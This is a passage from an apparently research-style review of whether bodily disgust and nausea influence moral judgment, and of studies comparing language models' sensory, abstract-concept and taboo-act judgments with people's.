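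The students in the second experiment reported feeling equally disgusted whichever man had misbehaved, so their feelings do not seem to explain why they judged one man's character more harshly. They appear to have inferred his character from a description of his habits. A language model could make the same inference from the same description.

### Calming the stomach

Core disgust involves the stomach. Muscle activity in the stomach normally follows a rhythm of about three cycles a minute, which electrodes on the skin can detect. In one experiment that Alladin and colleagues review, 80 people watched films of pus, faeces and vomit, films of injuries, or neutral scenes. Only the first kind weakened the normal rhythm, and it weakened more in people who reported more disgust (r = -.47). Most experiments of this kind have fewer than 50 participants and not all show the effect, so the true effect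 is probably smaller than the published estimates.

If this bodily reaction contributes to moral judgment, suppressing it should make people more lenient. Tracy, Steckler and Heltzel (2019) tested this in *The physiological basis of psychological disgust and moral judgments* using ginger, which reduces nausea. Participants swallowed capsules of ginger powder or sugar without knowing which, waited 40 minutes and then judged a series of acts, as Tracy describes in *Moral Offense or Stomachache?*, an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology.

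Those who had taken ginger were more lenient about urinating in a public pool, eating fully sanitised faeces, and buying an inflatable sex doll that looks like one's receptionist. Ginger did not affect judgments of drink-driving or failing to tip a server. It also did not affect judgments of a family that cooks its dead dog, which a separate group had rated as a severe violation. Tracy proposes that people rely on how their stomachs feel only when they have no firm opinion about the act.

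This is the most direct evidence that integral disgust affects moral judgment, but it has several weaknesses. Tracy and colleagues first had to show that ginger reduces disgust. In that study, with 242 people, the overall effect was not significant (p = .064). The effect on moderately disgusting pictures was just significant (p = .04), but Alladin and colleagues point out that it was one of 11 tests. If the tests were independent, there would be a 43% chance of getting at least one significant result by chance alone. However, Tracy and colleagues had predicted that only moderate violations would show an effect, and they found this pattern for moral judgments in other studies.

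Gray and colleagues add that nobody checked whether the ginger had reduced nausea. Ginger also reduces inflammation and stimulates circulation, so it may have worked in another way. Alladin and colleagues want to see the result replicated in a larger sample.

A trial of the anti-nausea drug domperidone gives firmer evidence about disgust itself. The drug acts on the stomach and barely enters the brain. Camilla Nord and colleagues gave 25 people domperidone on one occasion and a placebo on another, and rewarded them for looking at pictures of bodily waste. People on domperidone looked away less, but they reported just as much disgust. The stomach evidently affects how people behave around disgusting things. The trial was not designed to test moral judgments, but because the drug did not change how much disgust people reported, it is less likely to change what they say about right and wrong.

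To study moral judgment, Gray and colleagues gave 43 young adults propranolol, a drug that dampens a racing heart and other signs of arousal, and gave 47 others a placebo. About two hours later, both groups rated how immoral, harmful and gross various acts were. The analysis covered seven everyday wrongs, such as cheating in class, and three unusual purity violations: having sex with a corpse, rubbing faeces on a Bible and eating a dog after it dies.

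Gray and colleagues report that propranolol had no direct effect on moral judgment, where "direct" means an effect that remains after they account for how gross and harmful people found each act. If gut feelings make an act seem worse by making it seem more disgusting, that effect would count as indirect. They found an indirect effect of this kind for the purity violations. Ratings of grossness also predicted condemnation of those acts more strongly among people on the placebo (a slope of 0.74) than among people on propranolol (0.47).

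These results fit a limited version of the influence claim, in which arousal affects judgments of strange acts but not ordinary ones. But the difference between the slopes barely reached significance (p = .048), the researchers describe the analysis as partly exploratory, and there were only three purity violations. Propranolol also acts mainly on arousal, so the trial is weak evidence about nausea. An earlier trial with 40 people found that propranolol made them less willing to accept directly harming someone in a moral dilemma, the opposite of what its researchers expected.

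### People who lack a bodily signal

People who have lost a bodily signal, or never had it, are a closer comparison to a language model than people who take a drug, because a drug only weakens the signal for a few hours in someone who has had it all their life.

The insula is the obvious part of the brain to study because it combines signals from the organs. *Functional Dissociation of the Posterior and Anterior Insula in Moral Disgust* (2018) summarises brain-imaging research that found the insula active in physical disgust, in moral judgment and when people notice that someone has broken a norm. It also describes the idea that the back of the insula handles more basic feelings, while the front handles awareness of emotions and bodily states. But a region can be active during a judgment without being necessary for it, and only studies of people with damage to the insula can show whether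 it is necessary for moral judgment.

The most famous evidence from brain damage concerns a different area, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which lies behind the forehead. *The neurobiology of moral sense*, a 2013 review, describes patients with injuries there, who can be indifferent to violations of moral rules and show little empathy for victims. Those injured before the age of 16 may become severely antisocial and ignore the future consequences of their decisions. These patients are a poor comparison for a mind without nausea, because they have trouble with emotion and planning in general and their difficulties are not confined to purity.

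Studying other groups would be more informative and would test different claims. An adult with a damaged insula formed the concept "rotten" while their body was intact, so normal judgments would count against the influence claim but not the formation claim. Studying someone born without a sense of smell would test the formation claim, at least for smell. If their purity judgments were normal, they could have learned them from other people or through their remaining senses. Only learning from other people would give some reason to think a language model could acquire these judgments too.

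Differences in interoception among healthy people provide a weaker version of this test. In one of the ginger studies, people who paid more attention to bodily sensations judged more harshly after taking sugar, but not after taking ginger. This is what one would expect if people with weak interoception notice less nausea when they make moral judgments. However, Johnson and colleagues could not replicate a similar role for bodily attention that Schnall and colleagues reported in 2008.

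Alladin and colleagues describe an experiment in which 45 children aged 5 to 13 looked away from pictures of bodily waste much as adults do, but showed no change in stomach rhythm. The researchers suggest that children first learn from others what to avoid and only later develop the bodily reaction. If so, social learning comes before at least one of the feelings that supposedly ground it. However, the experimenters interrupted the pictures with short cartoons to keep the children's attention, which may have hidden a slow stomach response.

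### Is purity a kind of harm?

So far, this report has treated purity as a moral domain with its own emotion. Defenders of Moral Foundations Theory hold that purity began as a defence against poisons and disease, later extended to spiritual matters, and works separately from concern about harm. In their review, Gray and colleagues reject this account in favour of the Theory of Dyadic Morality, which Gray and Chelsea Schein developed. On this theory, people compare an act with a mental template in which someone intentionally damages a vulnerable victim, and condemn it more the more closely it matches.

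Moral judgments depend on the harm that people perceive. In Shweder's research, Brahmins in India condemned a son who ate chicken soon after his father's death. They believed that the meal would stop the father's soul from reaching the afterlife, which is about as serious a harm as anyone could do to him. An American reader might see only a harmless breach of a food rule.

Gray and colleagues reviewed 158 articles on purity and found nine meanings of the word. Avoiding disease appeared in 82% of the articles, respecting God in 51% and self-control in 25%. In 116 articles, the definition of purity did not match how the researchers measured it. When participants in another study rated standard examples of harmful and impure acts, the two ratings correlated at .89, and they rated the harmful acts as more impure than the supposedly impure ones.

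A correlation that high suggests that people often use "impure" to mean "very wrong". It doesn't show that people condemn an act because they see it as harmful. People who already think an act is wrong may look for a victim, as Haidt argued, and in the propranolol trial, ratings of immorality and ratings of harm each predicted the other.

That trial also provides some of the better evidence that people judge purity violations differently from other wrongs. Among participants who took the placebo, grossness predicted condemnation of purity violations much better than harm did (0.74 compared with 0.24), while harm was the better predictor for everyday wrongs (0.34 compared with 0.20). Donner and colleagues' meta-analysis also supports a special connection between disgust and purity, because disgust sensitivity was linked more strongly to purity than to other moral concerns.

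Gray and colleagues attribute such differences to how strange the acts are. Most people have no ready opinion about sex with a corpse, so they rely on how it makes them feel. According to their review, differences between harm and purity disappear when researchers choose acts that are equally strange and serious. Some purity researchers reject this matching because they consider strangeness part of what makes an act impure. The two sides therefore disagree about which experiment would be fair, and collecting more data with the existing stories will not resolve that disagreement.

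The harm account is more encouraging for language models because it would require them to represent what each community believes is harmful, and people often write such beliefs down. But if purity is nine loosely related concerns, a model could judge religious rules well and contamination poorly, and its average score on "purity" would not show the difference.

### Accidental impurity

Studies of accidents seemed for a time to support a separate purity domain. Maggots are just as disgusting when someone serves them by mistake, so if disgust drives condemnation, people should care less about intent when they judge impure acts. Liane Young and Rebecca Saxe found this pattern in 2011. Later researchers tested it in eight small-scale and two Western societies. In all ten, people judged breaking a food taboo deliberately as no worse, or only slightly worse, than breaking it by accident.

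Kupfer and colleagues noticed a flaw in Young and Saxe's story about eating a dog. In the accidental version, a person eats the family dog thinking it is beef, but their partner deliberately froze the dog's meat for food. People who condemned the accident may have been condemning the partner. Kupfer and colleagues wrote new stories in which the accidental versions involved no deliberate wrongdoing. Their second experiment, a registered report with 401 British participants, compared everyday disgusting acts with bizarre ones such as drinking urine.

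| Experiment and type of act | Deliberate | Accidental |
|---|---|---|
| Young and Saxe, harm | 6.68 | 2.05 |
| Young and Saxe, eating something taboo | 6.29 | 5.28 |
| Kupfer and colleagues, harm | 4.58 | 1.73 |
| Kupfer and colleagues, disgusting acts | 4.14 | 1.81 |
| Kupfer and colleagues, everyday disgusting acts | 4.51 | 1.57 |
| Kupfer and colleagues, bizarre disgusting acts | 3.90 | 1.24 |

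The figures are average ratings of wrongness, and the two teams used slightly different scales. With the new stories, intent strongly affected ratings of every kind of act. In the first experiment, its effect was slightly smaller for disgusting acts than for harmful ones (2.3 points compared with 2.9), but this gap was not statistically significant (p = .079).

These results are more convincing than the earlier ones for Britain and the United States because they come from many more stories. They do not cover sexual acts. They also do not overturn the ten-society finding, although Kupfer and colleagues point out that that finding relied on stories similar to the flawed ones.

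### Grading the three claims about the body

| Claim | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Influence, from incidental disgust | Poor | The average effect is close to zero after correction for publication bias |
| Influence, from integral disgust | Suggestive | Ginger softened judgments of moderate purity violations, but the evidence that it reduces disgust is thin |
| Formation | Mostly untested | Correlations with disgust sensitivity fit the claim but have several other explanations |
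| Constitution, simple version | Evidence against | People went on condemning the dog dinner as strongly after taking ginger |

The more careful version of the constitution claim, which requires only a disposition to feel disapproval, is compatible with all of these results.

The formation claim, which matters most for models, has had the least direct testing. Disgust sensitivity might reflect a lifetime of strong bodily reactions that shaped a person's concepts, but it might equally reflect religion, sexual attitudes or a tendency to give extreme ratings. The experiment with children is slight evidence against the claim. Comparing people born without a sense of smell to people born with one would be more informative than collecting more questionnaires.

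If bodily feelings do affect moral verdicts, the ginger and propranolol results suggest which acts to test models on. The effects appeared for odd acts, and with ginger only for those that people did not already condemn strongly. Eating sanitised faeces would therefore be a better test of whether lacking a body impairs a model's moral judgments than the case of a family that eats its dog, which people seem to condemn without much influence from nausea.

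## How much of bodily experience can be learned from text?

The argument for expecting trouble also depends on a second premise, that writing leaves out what bodily experience contributes to judgment. In the most direct tests of this premise, which don't involve morality, researchers ask people how strongly they experience the thing a word stands for, such as coffee, through smell, taste or sensations inside the body. They then ask the same question of a model that has never smelled or tasted anything and compare the answers.

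### Does meaning need the senses?

The formation claim belongs to a wider view called grounded cognition. According to *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them*, its supporters developed it in opposition to the standard view in cognitive science, which holds that concepts are abstract symbols, much like words in an inner language. If the grounded view is right, a system that has only read the word "rotten" has learned only how that word relates to other words.

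Kadambi and colleagues argue that signals from inside the body differ in kind from sights and sounds, because an animal must keep its temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits to stay alive. On that view, developers could not give a model nausea just by adding another type of input.

The main evidence for grounded cognition is the sensory and motor brain activity that occurs when people process words. Critics say this activity may not be part of a word's meaning. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* sets out three possibilities. Re-creating an experience might be necessary for understanding a word, might help without being necessary, or might be a side effect.

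People born without one of the senses can help show how much of bodily experience can be learned from language. In research at Johns Hopkins University described by the US National Eye Institute (2021), people born blind understood, much as sighted people do, that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why. This points against the philosopher John Locke's view that people born blind could never truly understand colour and could learn that marigolds are yellow only as an arbitrary fact. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, reports that many blind people also know that red is closer to orange than to green and that colours form a circle. They must have learned this from other people, because nobody can touch, smell or taste a colour.

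Blind people's knowledge of how things look has gaps, however. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* describes an experiment in which blind and sighted people agreed that elephants are larger than cows, but only the sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows. In another experiment, most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruits and vegetables when asked, but did not use colour to sort them into groups.

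Blind people still have a body and their other senses, so they show only that language can make up for one missing sense. People with no sense of smell would be a closer comparison for disgust. A language model lacks every sense but has read far more than any person. *Language writ large* proposes that models appear to understand because human language, in very large amounts, has regularities that partly make up for the missing senses.

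*Symbols and grounding in large language models* suggests looking for measurable differences between a model's concepts and a person's, especially where grounding should matter most. If nobody can find any, there is little reason to think that grounding matters for the question at hand. This approach is more practical than asking whether a model "really" understands a word, which philosophers are unlikely to settle soon.

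### Rating words one sense at a time

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, looked for such differences in 4,442 words that thousands of people had already rated for two large collections. Seven of the ratings covered qualities not tied to a particular sense or movement, such as how good or bad, how exciting and how easy to imagine the thing is. Six measured how much people experience the thing through each of six senses, including interoception, and five measured how much they experience it by moving parts of the body, such as the legs or the mouth.

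Xu and colleagues gave two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the same instructions that human raters had received. On the seven non-sensory ratings, the median correlation with people's average ratings was 0.64 for GPT-3.5 and 0.77 for GPT-4. On the sensory and motor ratings, the medians were lower, at 0.35 and 0.57.

Xu, Peng and colleagues later added two Google models, PaLM and Gemini. In the published version, *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (2025), they also tested whether each model agreed with individual people less than another person would. They found no evidence that it did in 16 of 28 comparisons on non-sensory ratings, but only 4 of 24 on sensory ratings and 2 of 20 on motor ratings. They concluded that language alone gives a model a poor picture of the sensory and motor aspects of a concept.

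Differences between the models make this conclusion less secure. GPT-4 accounted for all six successes on sensory and motor ratings. On interoception, the sense closest to nausea, it agreed with individual people almost as well as people agreed with one another (d = 0.11), while the other three models fell far short (d = 1.84 to 4.06). None of the four models has a body, so lacking one cannot be the whole reason the other three did badly.

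Further training can also close part of the gap. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a study in which Wu and colleagues trained models on some of the human sensory ratings and substantially improved their performance. The training may have reorganised how the models relate words to each other. It may also have taught them how people use the rating scale, in which case the earlier scores understated what the models had already learned from text.

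### What adding images changed

Xu and colleagues tested whether training on images helps models match human ratings. They compared GPT-4 and Gemini, which learned from images and text, with GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which learned from text alone. If images help, the image-trained models should improve most on ratings closely related to sight. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.27 to 0.76 for sight and from 0.26 to 0.91 for how easy a thing is to imagine. Across all 18 ratings, closeness to sight explained 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, but only 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM.

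The models in each pair also differed in size and in other ways that the companies have not disclosed, so images may not account for all of the improvement. In *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which they believed to be similar in size. GPT-4o can also handle sound and video, but it matched people's ratings for sight much less well (0.44, compared with 0.69 for GPT-4).

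Images contain little direct information about smell, taste or nausea. *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (Ciaccio and Rinaldi, 2025), a commentary on Xu and colleagues' work, proposes testing models trained on sounds or smells. It also raises the possibility that human concepts draw on only some of the senses, since sight seems to dominate and people comparatively neglect taste and smell. If human concepts draw little on smell, a model's inability to smell should not much limit how well it represents them.

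### Listing what comes to mind

A rating question specifies which sense the model should consider. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) examined what happens when the model has to choose what matters about a concept. They studied abstract concepts, such as justice, which are a useful comparison for moral concepts because "wrong" and "purity" are also abstract.

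Chlapanis and colleagues repeated a 2018 experiment in which people read abstract nouns and wrote down four properties or situations that each one brought to mind. They gave 293 of these nouns to 21 models, ten times each, with the original instructions. An AI model then sorted every answer into one of four categories. For "sympathy", for example, "hug" is sensorimotor (something people can sense or do), "friends" is social, "joy" is an internal state or emotion, and "sun" is a verbal association, a word linked to the noun without describing it. Verbal associations also included other abstract words.

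For each noun, Chlapanis and colleagues calculated the share of answers in each category. They then correlated the models' shares with people's shares across all the nouns and averaged the correlations for the four categories. A model scores well only if it mentions feelings for the same nouns as people do, not just equally often overall.

Chlapanis and colleagues compared the scores with the human ceiling, which is the agreement between two independent groups of people on the same task and the highest score a model can be expected to reach. They estimated this ceiling at 0.97. The best of the 21 models, Llama 3.1 70B, reached about 0.38. The table shows the results for three leading models, along with their scores on a rating task that the team also gave them.

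| | Answers naming internal states or emotions | Answers that were verbal associations | Match with people when listing | Match with people when rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32.5% | 26.0% | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.5% | 44.7% | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.5% | 48.1% | 0.26 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.6% | 47.9% | 0.26 | 0.72 |

The models named feelings less than half as often as people did and relied much more on verbal associations. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and the models resembled one another more than they resembled people.

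Chlapanis and colleagues tried several ways to close the gap. When asked for eight or twelve properties instead of four, the models still mentioned internal states at no more than half the human rate. Telling them to write what would first occur to an ordinary person raised the highest score among the three leading models to only 0.34. Telling them to recall moments when they had personally experienced the concept lowered all three scores, perhaps because they have no such memories.

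The original nouns were German, so translation might explain some of the mismatch. But a second experiment with 235 abstract English words and different categories gave almost the same result. The best model reached 0.37 against a ceiling of 0.92.

The gap is probably somewhat exaggerated, though. The ceiling was calculated as if one team had labelled all the answers, but different teams labelled the people's and the models'. Two researchers who independently labelled the same answers agreed on only 69% of them. Models also fell well short on concrete words in the second experiment, where the best score was 0.53 against a ceiling of 0.92. Some of the mismatch must therefore come from the task or the labelling rather than from how models represent abstract concepts.

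The shortage of feelings is harder to dismiss, because it remained when the researchers labelled three models' answers by hand. But the experiment counted emotions, motives and other mental processes as "internal states", so the result is evidence that models leave out emotions such as joy and fear, and only indirect evidence about bodily sensations such as nausea.

### Knowing without using

The same models did far better on the rating task. Chlapanis and colleagues had them rate 751 nouns from 1 to 7 on 14 dimensions, including colour, taste and smell, emotion and morality. The ratings from the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's ratings, about 0.1 below the human ceiling. The gap between the tasks remained on 93 words that appeared in both, so the choice of words does not explain it. On those words, the 21 models averaged 78% of the human ceiling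 when rating and 32% when listing.

These results also update Xu and colleagues' findings. On the sensory dimensions, ratings from the six models with the highest overall scores correlated with people's at 0.84 to 0.89, which Chlapanis and colleagues consider as good as human performance. Size made a large difference within Google's Gemma 3 family, where the correlation rose from -0.09 in a small model to 0.70 in a larger one. Training on images did not obviously help, since the text-only model gave better ratings in each of two pairs of similar Qwen models. Movement remained a weak point, with a correlation of only 0.12 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but movement has little to do with disgust.

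A model can perform differently on rating and listing tasks because rating "justice" for emotion only requires it to estimate how closely two named ideas are related, while listing associations with the word requires it to select a few from thousands. Text prediction trains it to favour words that usually appear together, and people may not often write down the feelings that a word brings up in them. Similarly, the blind people who could name the colours of fruit did not use that knowledge when sorting.

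Post-training seems to widen the gap. Chlapanis and colleagues compared two small models with versions that had not been post-trained. Those versions named internal states more often (24% compared with 17% for one model, 23% compared with 18% for the other) and matched people better. They still produced far too many verbal associations, so part of the gap must come from text prediction. The comparison is rough because the versions without post-training needed extra examples to do the task, and those examples influence the answers.

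Chlapanis and colleagues then looked for the missing information inside two Gemma 3 models. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity down into thousands of separate "features", many of which respond to a recognisable theme. They recorded how active each feature was when the model was about to list a word's properties, and compared this with people's ratings of the word.

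For most dimensions, the best feature had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8 with people's ratings. In some cases it matched people better than the model's own ratings did. For example, the smallest Gemma model's sensory ratings did not correlate positively with people's, but one of its features, which responded to food and taste, had a correlation of 0.58 with people's sensory ratings. Picking the best of many features inflates these correlations somewhat, but probably not enough to produce a correlation of 0.58 by chance.

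The researchers amplified the features to check that they affected the model's answers. Amplifying the feature for internal states raised the share of answers naming such states by 9.4 percentage points. This did not make the model list properties as people do, because it shifted the answers for every word in the same direction, whereas people mention feelings only for some words. The analysis covers only two small models from one family, but it suggests that these models learn a good deal about sensation and feeling from text and then fail to use it.

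### The word "disgust" and the names of diseases

None of the 14 dimensions in *The Grounding Gap* covered nausea or other sensations from the organs, but the ratings collected by Lee and colleagues did. They asked four OpenAI models to rate, from 0 to 5, how strongly people experience each of 3,611 words through each of six senses. The table shows how closely the two larger models' ratings correlated with people's, and the average correlation between the ratings of two groups of ten people.

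| Sense | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Smell | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Interoception | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Touch | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Hearing | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Sight | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.70 |

On the three senses most involved in disgust, GPT-4o matched people as well as people matched each other. The comparison slightly favors the models, because the average of a whole group is easier to match than the average of ten people. Still, the results are the reverse of what one would expect if lacking a body were the main problem. GPT-4o was weakest on touch and sight, even though it was trained on images.

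Lee and colleagues then examined 315 words on which both larger models differed sharply from people. People and models both rated "disgust" high on interoception, meaning that it is felt strongly inside the body. But people also gave high interoception ratings to some diseases, including "leukemia", "rabies" and "psychosis", and the models rated these lower. Lee and colleagues suggest that people were thinking of pain or fear, while the models relied on definitions. Leukemia, for example, is defined as a cancer of the blood, which nobody can feel directly.

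Other words fit this explanation. The models rated "saline" high for taste, because salt water is salty, but people did not, probably because they know saline from hospitals. The models also tended to exaggerate smell and taste. Among the words with the largest disagreements, they rated smell too high for 42 and too low for only two. For example, they associated "nostril" strongly with smell, although people don't usually smell a nostril.

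A model could therefore underestimate how strongly people react to a disease described in clinical terms, and overestimate how strongly they react to something merely associated with a smell. Both predictions rest on a few words and on models from 2023 and 2024. Leukaemia and psychosis also don't typically trigger disgust, so words such as "vomit", "pus" and "maggot" would be a better test.

### Beauty and the stomach

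*Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi, 2026) compares how people and models relate disgust and bodily sensations to beauty. The human responses came from an earlier Japanese-language study with 511 participants and 347 photographs. For each picture, participants rated how beautiful it was, chose the three emotions they felt most strongly, and clicked on an outline of the body to show where they felt something. Abe and colleagues showed the same pictures to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash and asked them similar questions.

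Like people, the models gave lower beauty ratings to pictures that caused more disgust, anxiety or disappointment. Their average beauty ratings were 1.3 to 1.4 points too high on the nine-point scale, but still closer to the human average than a typical person's ratings were.

The models' reports of bodily sensations differed from people's. People felt more in the upper abdomen when they looked at beautiful pictures, and no other part of the body was significantly linked with beauty. Most of the models didn't show this link, and instead reported weaker sensations in the hands and feet for more beautiful pictures. People felt exciting pictures in the lower abdomen, while the models often reported stronger sensations all over the body.

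Abe and colleagues suggest that text contains less information about feelings inside the body than about the outside world. Two people looking at a rotten apple can check that they both call it brown, but neither can check what the other feels in their stomach. People also differ in how well they notice such sensations and put them into words. This is probably the best argument for premise 2, because it explains why even a large amount of writing might describe nausea poorly.

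But the experiment is weak evidence for that argument. People clicked on a picture of a body, while the models gave a number for each of seven named parts, so the tasks differed. The main analysis linked bodily sensations to beauty and excitement, not disgust, so it doesn't show whether models misplace nausea. Post-training may also explain the models' answers. Abe and colleagues point out that one of the published principles Anthropic used to train Claude favours responses that do not imply having a body. A model trained this way might answer badly about its own stomach even if it could correctly identify where most people feel sick.

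### What to expect from moral judgments

Large models can rate how much a word relates to smell, taste or emotion nearly as well as people do, so Premise 2 is too strong if it means that models cannot learn about bodily experience from text. There is stronger evidence for a gap between models and people when nobody tells the model which experiences to consider, and when the question is where in the body a feeling occurs.

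Researchers usually collect moral judgments as ratings, the task models do best. Recent large models should therefore predict people's average verdicts fairly well, even about acts involving filth or contamination. Small models should do worse, because they were much worse at rating sensory words. Models' explanations of their verdicts should differ from people's more than the verdicts do, mentioning feelings less often and familiar associations, such as rules and customs, more often.

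But rating an act's wrongness differs slightly from rating a word, because the question mentions only wrongness and the reader has to bring in disgust. This should matter little for a familiar act such as eating a dead pet, because people have written about such acts and a model can learn the verdict directly. Few people have written about eating sanitised faeces. To judge that act as people do, a model may have to work out how disgusting it is and use that in its verdict, and models were bad at using such information unprompted in *The Grounding Gap*. If that is the problem, asking a model how disgusting an act is before asking how wrong it is should bring its verdicts closer to people's. The extra question will not help if the model has not learned how disgusting people find the act.

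## Do models condemn harmless but disgusting acts as people do?

Recent models should match people's verdicts most easily on acts that people have often written about. Some of the most discussed acts in moral psychology come from research on moral dumbfounding, in which people firmly hold that an act is wrong but can't give a reason that survives challenge. Haidt took dumbfounding as evidence that feeling drives moral judgment. If he was right, a system that feels no revulsion might not judge these acts to be wrong.

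### The interview about Julie and Mark

Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) reported the original experiment in *Moral dumbfounding*, a departmental report from Lund University. They interviewed about 30 University of Virginia students about a set of stories. In the best-known one, a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, decide to have sex while on holiday in France. Julie is taking birth control pills and Mark uses a condom. They enjoy it, decide not to do it again, and keep it a secret, which makes them feel closer. Another story involves eating human flesh.

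The interviewer played devil's advocate. If a student mentioned inbreeding, the interviewer pointed to the two forms of contraception. If a student said Julie and Mark would suffer emotionally, the interviewer replied that the story ruled this out. If a student called the act disgusting, the interviewer replied that disgust does not make an act wrong. The researchers looked for signs of dumbfounding: confusion, abandoned arguments, unsupported assertions such as "It's just wrong", and admissions that they had no reason.

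At the start, 20% of the students said that what Julie and Mark did was OK. By the end, 32% did, so about two-thirds still condemned it. On Haidt's theory, a flash of revulsion produces the verdict before people search for reasons, so they keep the verdict when the search fails. But a student might go on condemning the act for a reason that the interviewer had dismissed without refuting, so the two-thirds figure doesn't measure dumbfounding.

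### Did the students have reasons after all?

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, argued that most people do not believe the story. They asked 24 students to rate how believable its details were, from 0 to 100. The students found it believable that Julie and Mark would keep the secret (83), but not that their relationship would be unharmed (25) or that nobody would suffer any bad consequences (20).

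The researchers then repeated the interview with 28 other students. Of the 21 who condemned the act, none changed their mind when challenged, and 15 said at some point that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. By Haidt's criteria, they were dumbfounded. Yet all 21 doubted that the act would have no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, most said that they felt pressed to drop their reasons or thought they were supposed to assume that nobody was harmed.

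A third study, by Royzman and colleagues, used a stricter test. Over several weeks, 53 students judged the act in the story, said whether they believed it was harmless, and said whether breaking a moral norm is wrong when nobody gets hurt. Only 14 believed both that the act was harmless and that harmless acts are acceptable, and four of those 14 had condemned it. In interviews, one of the four withdrew her verdict, one gave up the principle, and one explained that he had only been describing what society thinks. The fourth kept both his verdict and the principle, so the study's dumbfounding rate was one in 53.

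That rate is low partly because most of the 53 could not have counted as dumbfounded, whatever they said in an interview. Of the three who sincerely condemned the act without a reason, one was dumbfounded, but three people are too few for any estimate. The study is more informative about disgust. Students who felt more disgusted by the story were more likely to condemn it, but the link was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for whether students believed the relationship would survive.

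*A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding* (Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2019) proposes a different reason for condemning these acts. People can accept that no harm occurred and still condemn the risk, as most do with a drunk driver who gets home safely. Among 238 Americans, those who thought the acts had been more likely to cause harm judged them more wrong. The correlation was .64 for a version of the story about first cousins and .42 for a story about cannibalism. In a later experiment, drawing people's attention to harms that could have happened made their judgments harsher.

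This last result shows that reasons affect these judgments, but it does not rule out an effect of disgust. In another experiment by Royzman and colleagues, perceived risk, disgust and wrongness all correlated with one another. They acknowledge that people who already condemn an act may also expect it to end badly.

### Dumbfounding without disgust

Cillian McHugh and his colleagues have defended dumbfounding as a real but less common effect. In earlier work they argued that Royzman's test excludes too many people, because someone may endorse a reason a researcher offers without having based their judgment on it. They estimated its rate of false exclusions at 50%, compared with less than 10% for their own test.

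In *Just wrong?*, McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used a standard questionnaire to look for dumbfounding outside Western countries. Participants judged each story, read three counterarguments and then chose one of three answers: there is nothing wrong with the act, it is wrong and I can give a valid reason, or it is wrong but I can't think of a reason. The table shows how many people chose the last answer, the only one counted as dumbfounding. The third group came mainly from the Middle East and North Africa, and some of its members did not answer every question.

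| Story | China (42 people) | India (181) | Mainly Middle East and North Africa (253) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man steals a drug to save his wife | 19% | 11% | 12% |
| Someone pushes a person off a bridge to save five others | 21% | 26% | 19% |
| A brother and sister have sex | 17% | 18% | not asked |
| A lab assistant eats meat from a corpse | 31% | 24% | not asked |
| A son breaks a promise to his dying mother | not asked | not asked | 9% |
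| A family eats its dead dog | not asked | not asked | 16% |

In the third group, 64% of people at first called eating the dog wrong. Even after the counterarguments, about half of the group said they could give a valid reason for condemning it, three times as many as said they had none. Some of those who said they had none may have wanted to avoid typing an explanation, because the questionnaire required one from anyone who claimed to have a reason.

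Dumbfounding does not seem to require disgust. Pushing someone to their death, as in the bridge story, is not disgusting in the way that eating a corpse is, yet people in India and in the third group failed to give a reason for their judgment about as often as they did for the cannibal and dog stories. In China, the cannibal story had the highest rate of dumbfounding, but the differences between stories were not statistically significant.

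*Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)*, a theoretical paper by McHugh and others, offers an explanation that does not rely on revulsion. When a taboo act comes up, people usually call it wrong, perhaps express disgust, and change the subject. They learn the label through repetition but rarely hear the reasons, so they have little to say when an interviewer asks for a reason. A language model could learn these verdicts similarly, since writers may also call taboo acts wrong without explaining why.

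### What GPT-5 and its predecessors said about the dog

*Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?*, a 2025 preprint, tested three OpenAI models (GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5) on stories about harmless taboo acts. The models' verdicts resembled people's, but the models condemned the acts slightly less and were slightly less inclined to say someone should prevent them. Their judgments of how wrong an act was could be predicted from how bothersome it seemed, but not from how harmful it seemed.

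The preprint describes "botherness" as an analogue of an emotional reaction. The idea goes back to the 1993 interviews, in which Haidt and colleagues asked people to imagine seeing the act and then asked, "Would it bother you, or would you not care?" From a person, the answer is at least a rough report of a feeling. From a model, it could be one of several things:

- an estimate of how much the act would bother most people
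- a restatement of the model's verdict, since people tend to describe the same acts as wrong and as bothersome
- a report of some internal state that does the work of discomfort

A correlation between bothersomeness and wrongness fits all three. Models' reports about their feelings also call for caution. Harvard's Ash Center describes a study in which Sarah Hubbard, David Kidd and Andrei Stupu gave difficult ethical tradeoffs to versions of Claude, GPT, Llama and DeepSeek. The models reported feeling conflicted and then made sweeping, decisive choices. If the conflict a model reports has so little connection with its choices, the bother it reports may not cause its verdicts either.

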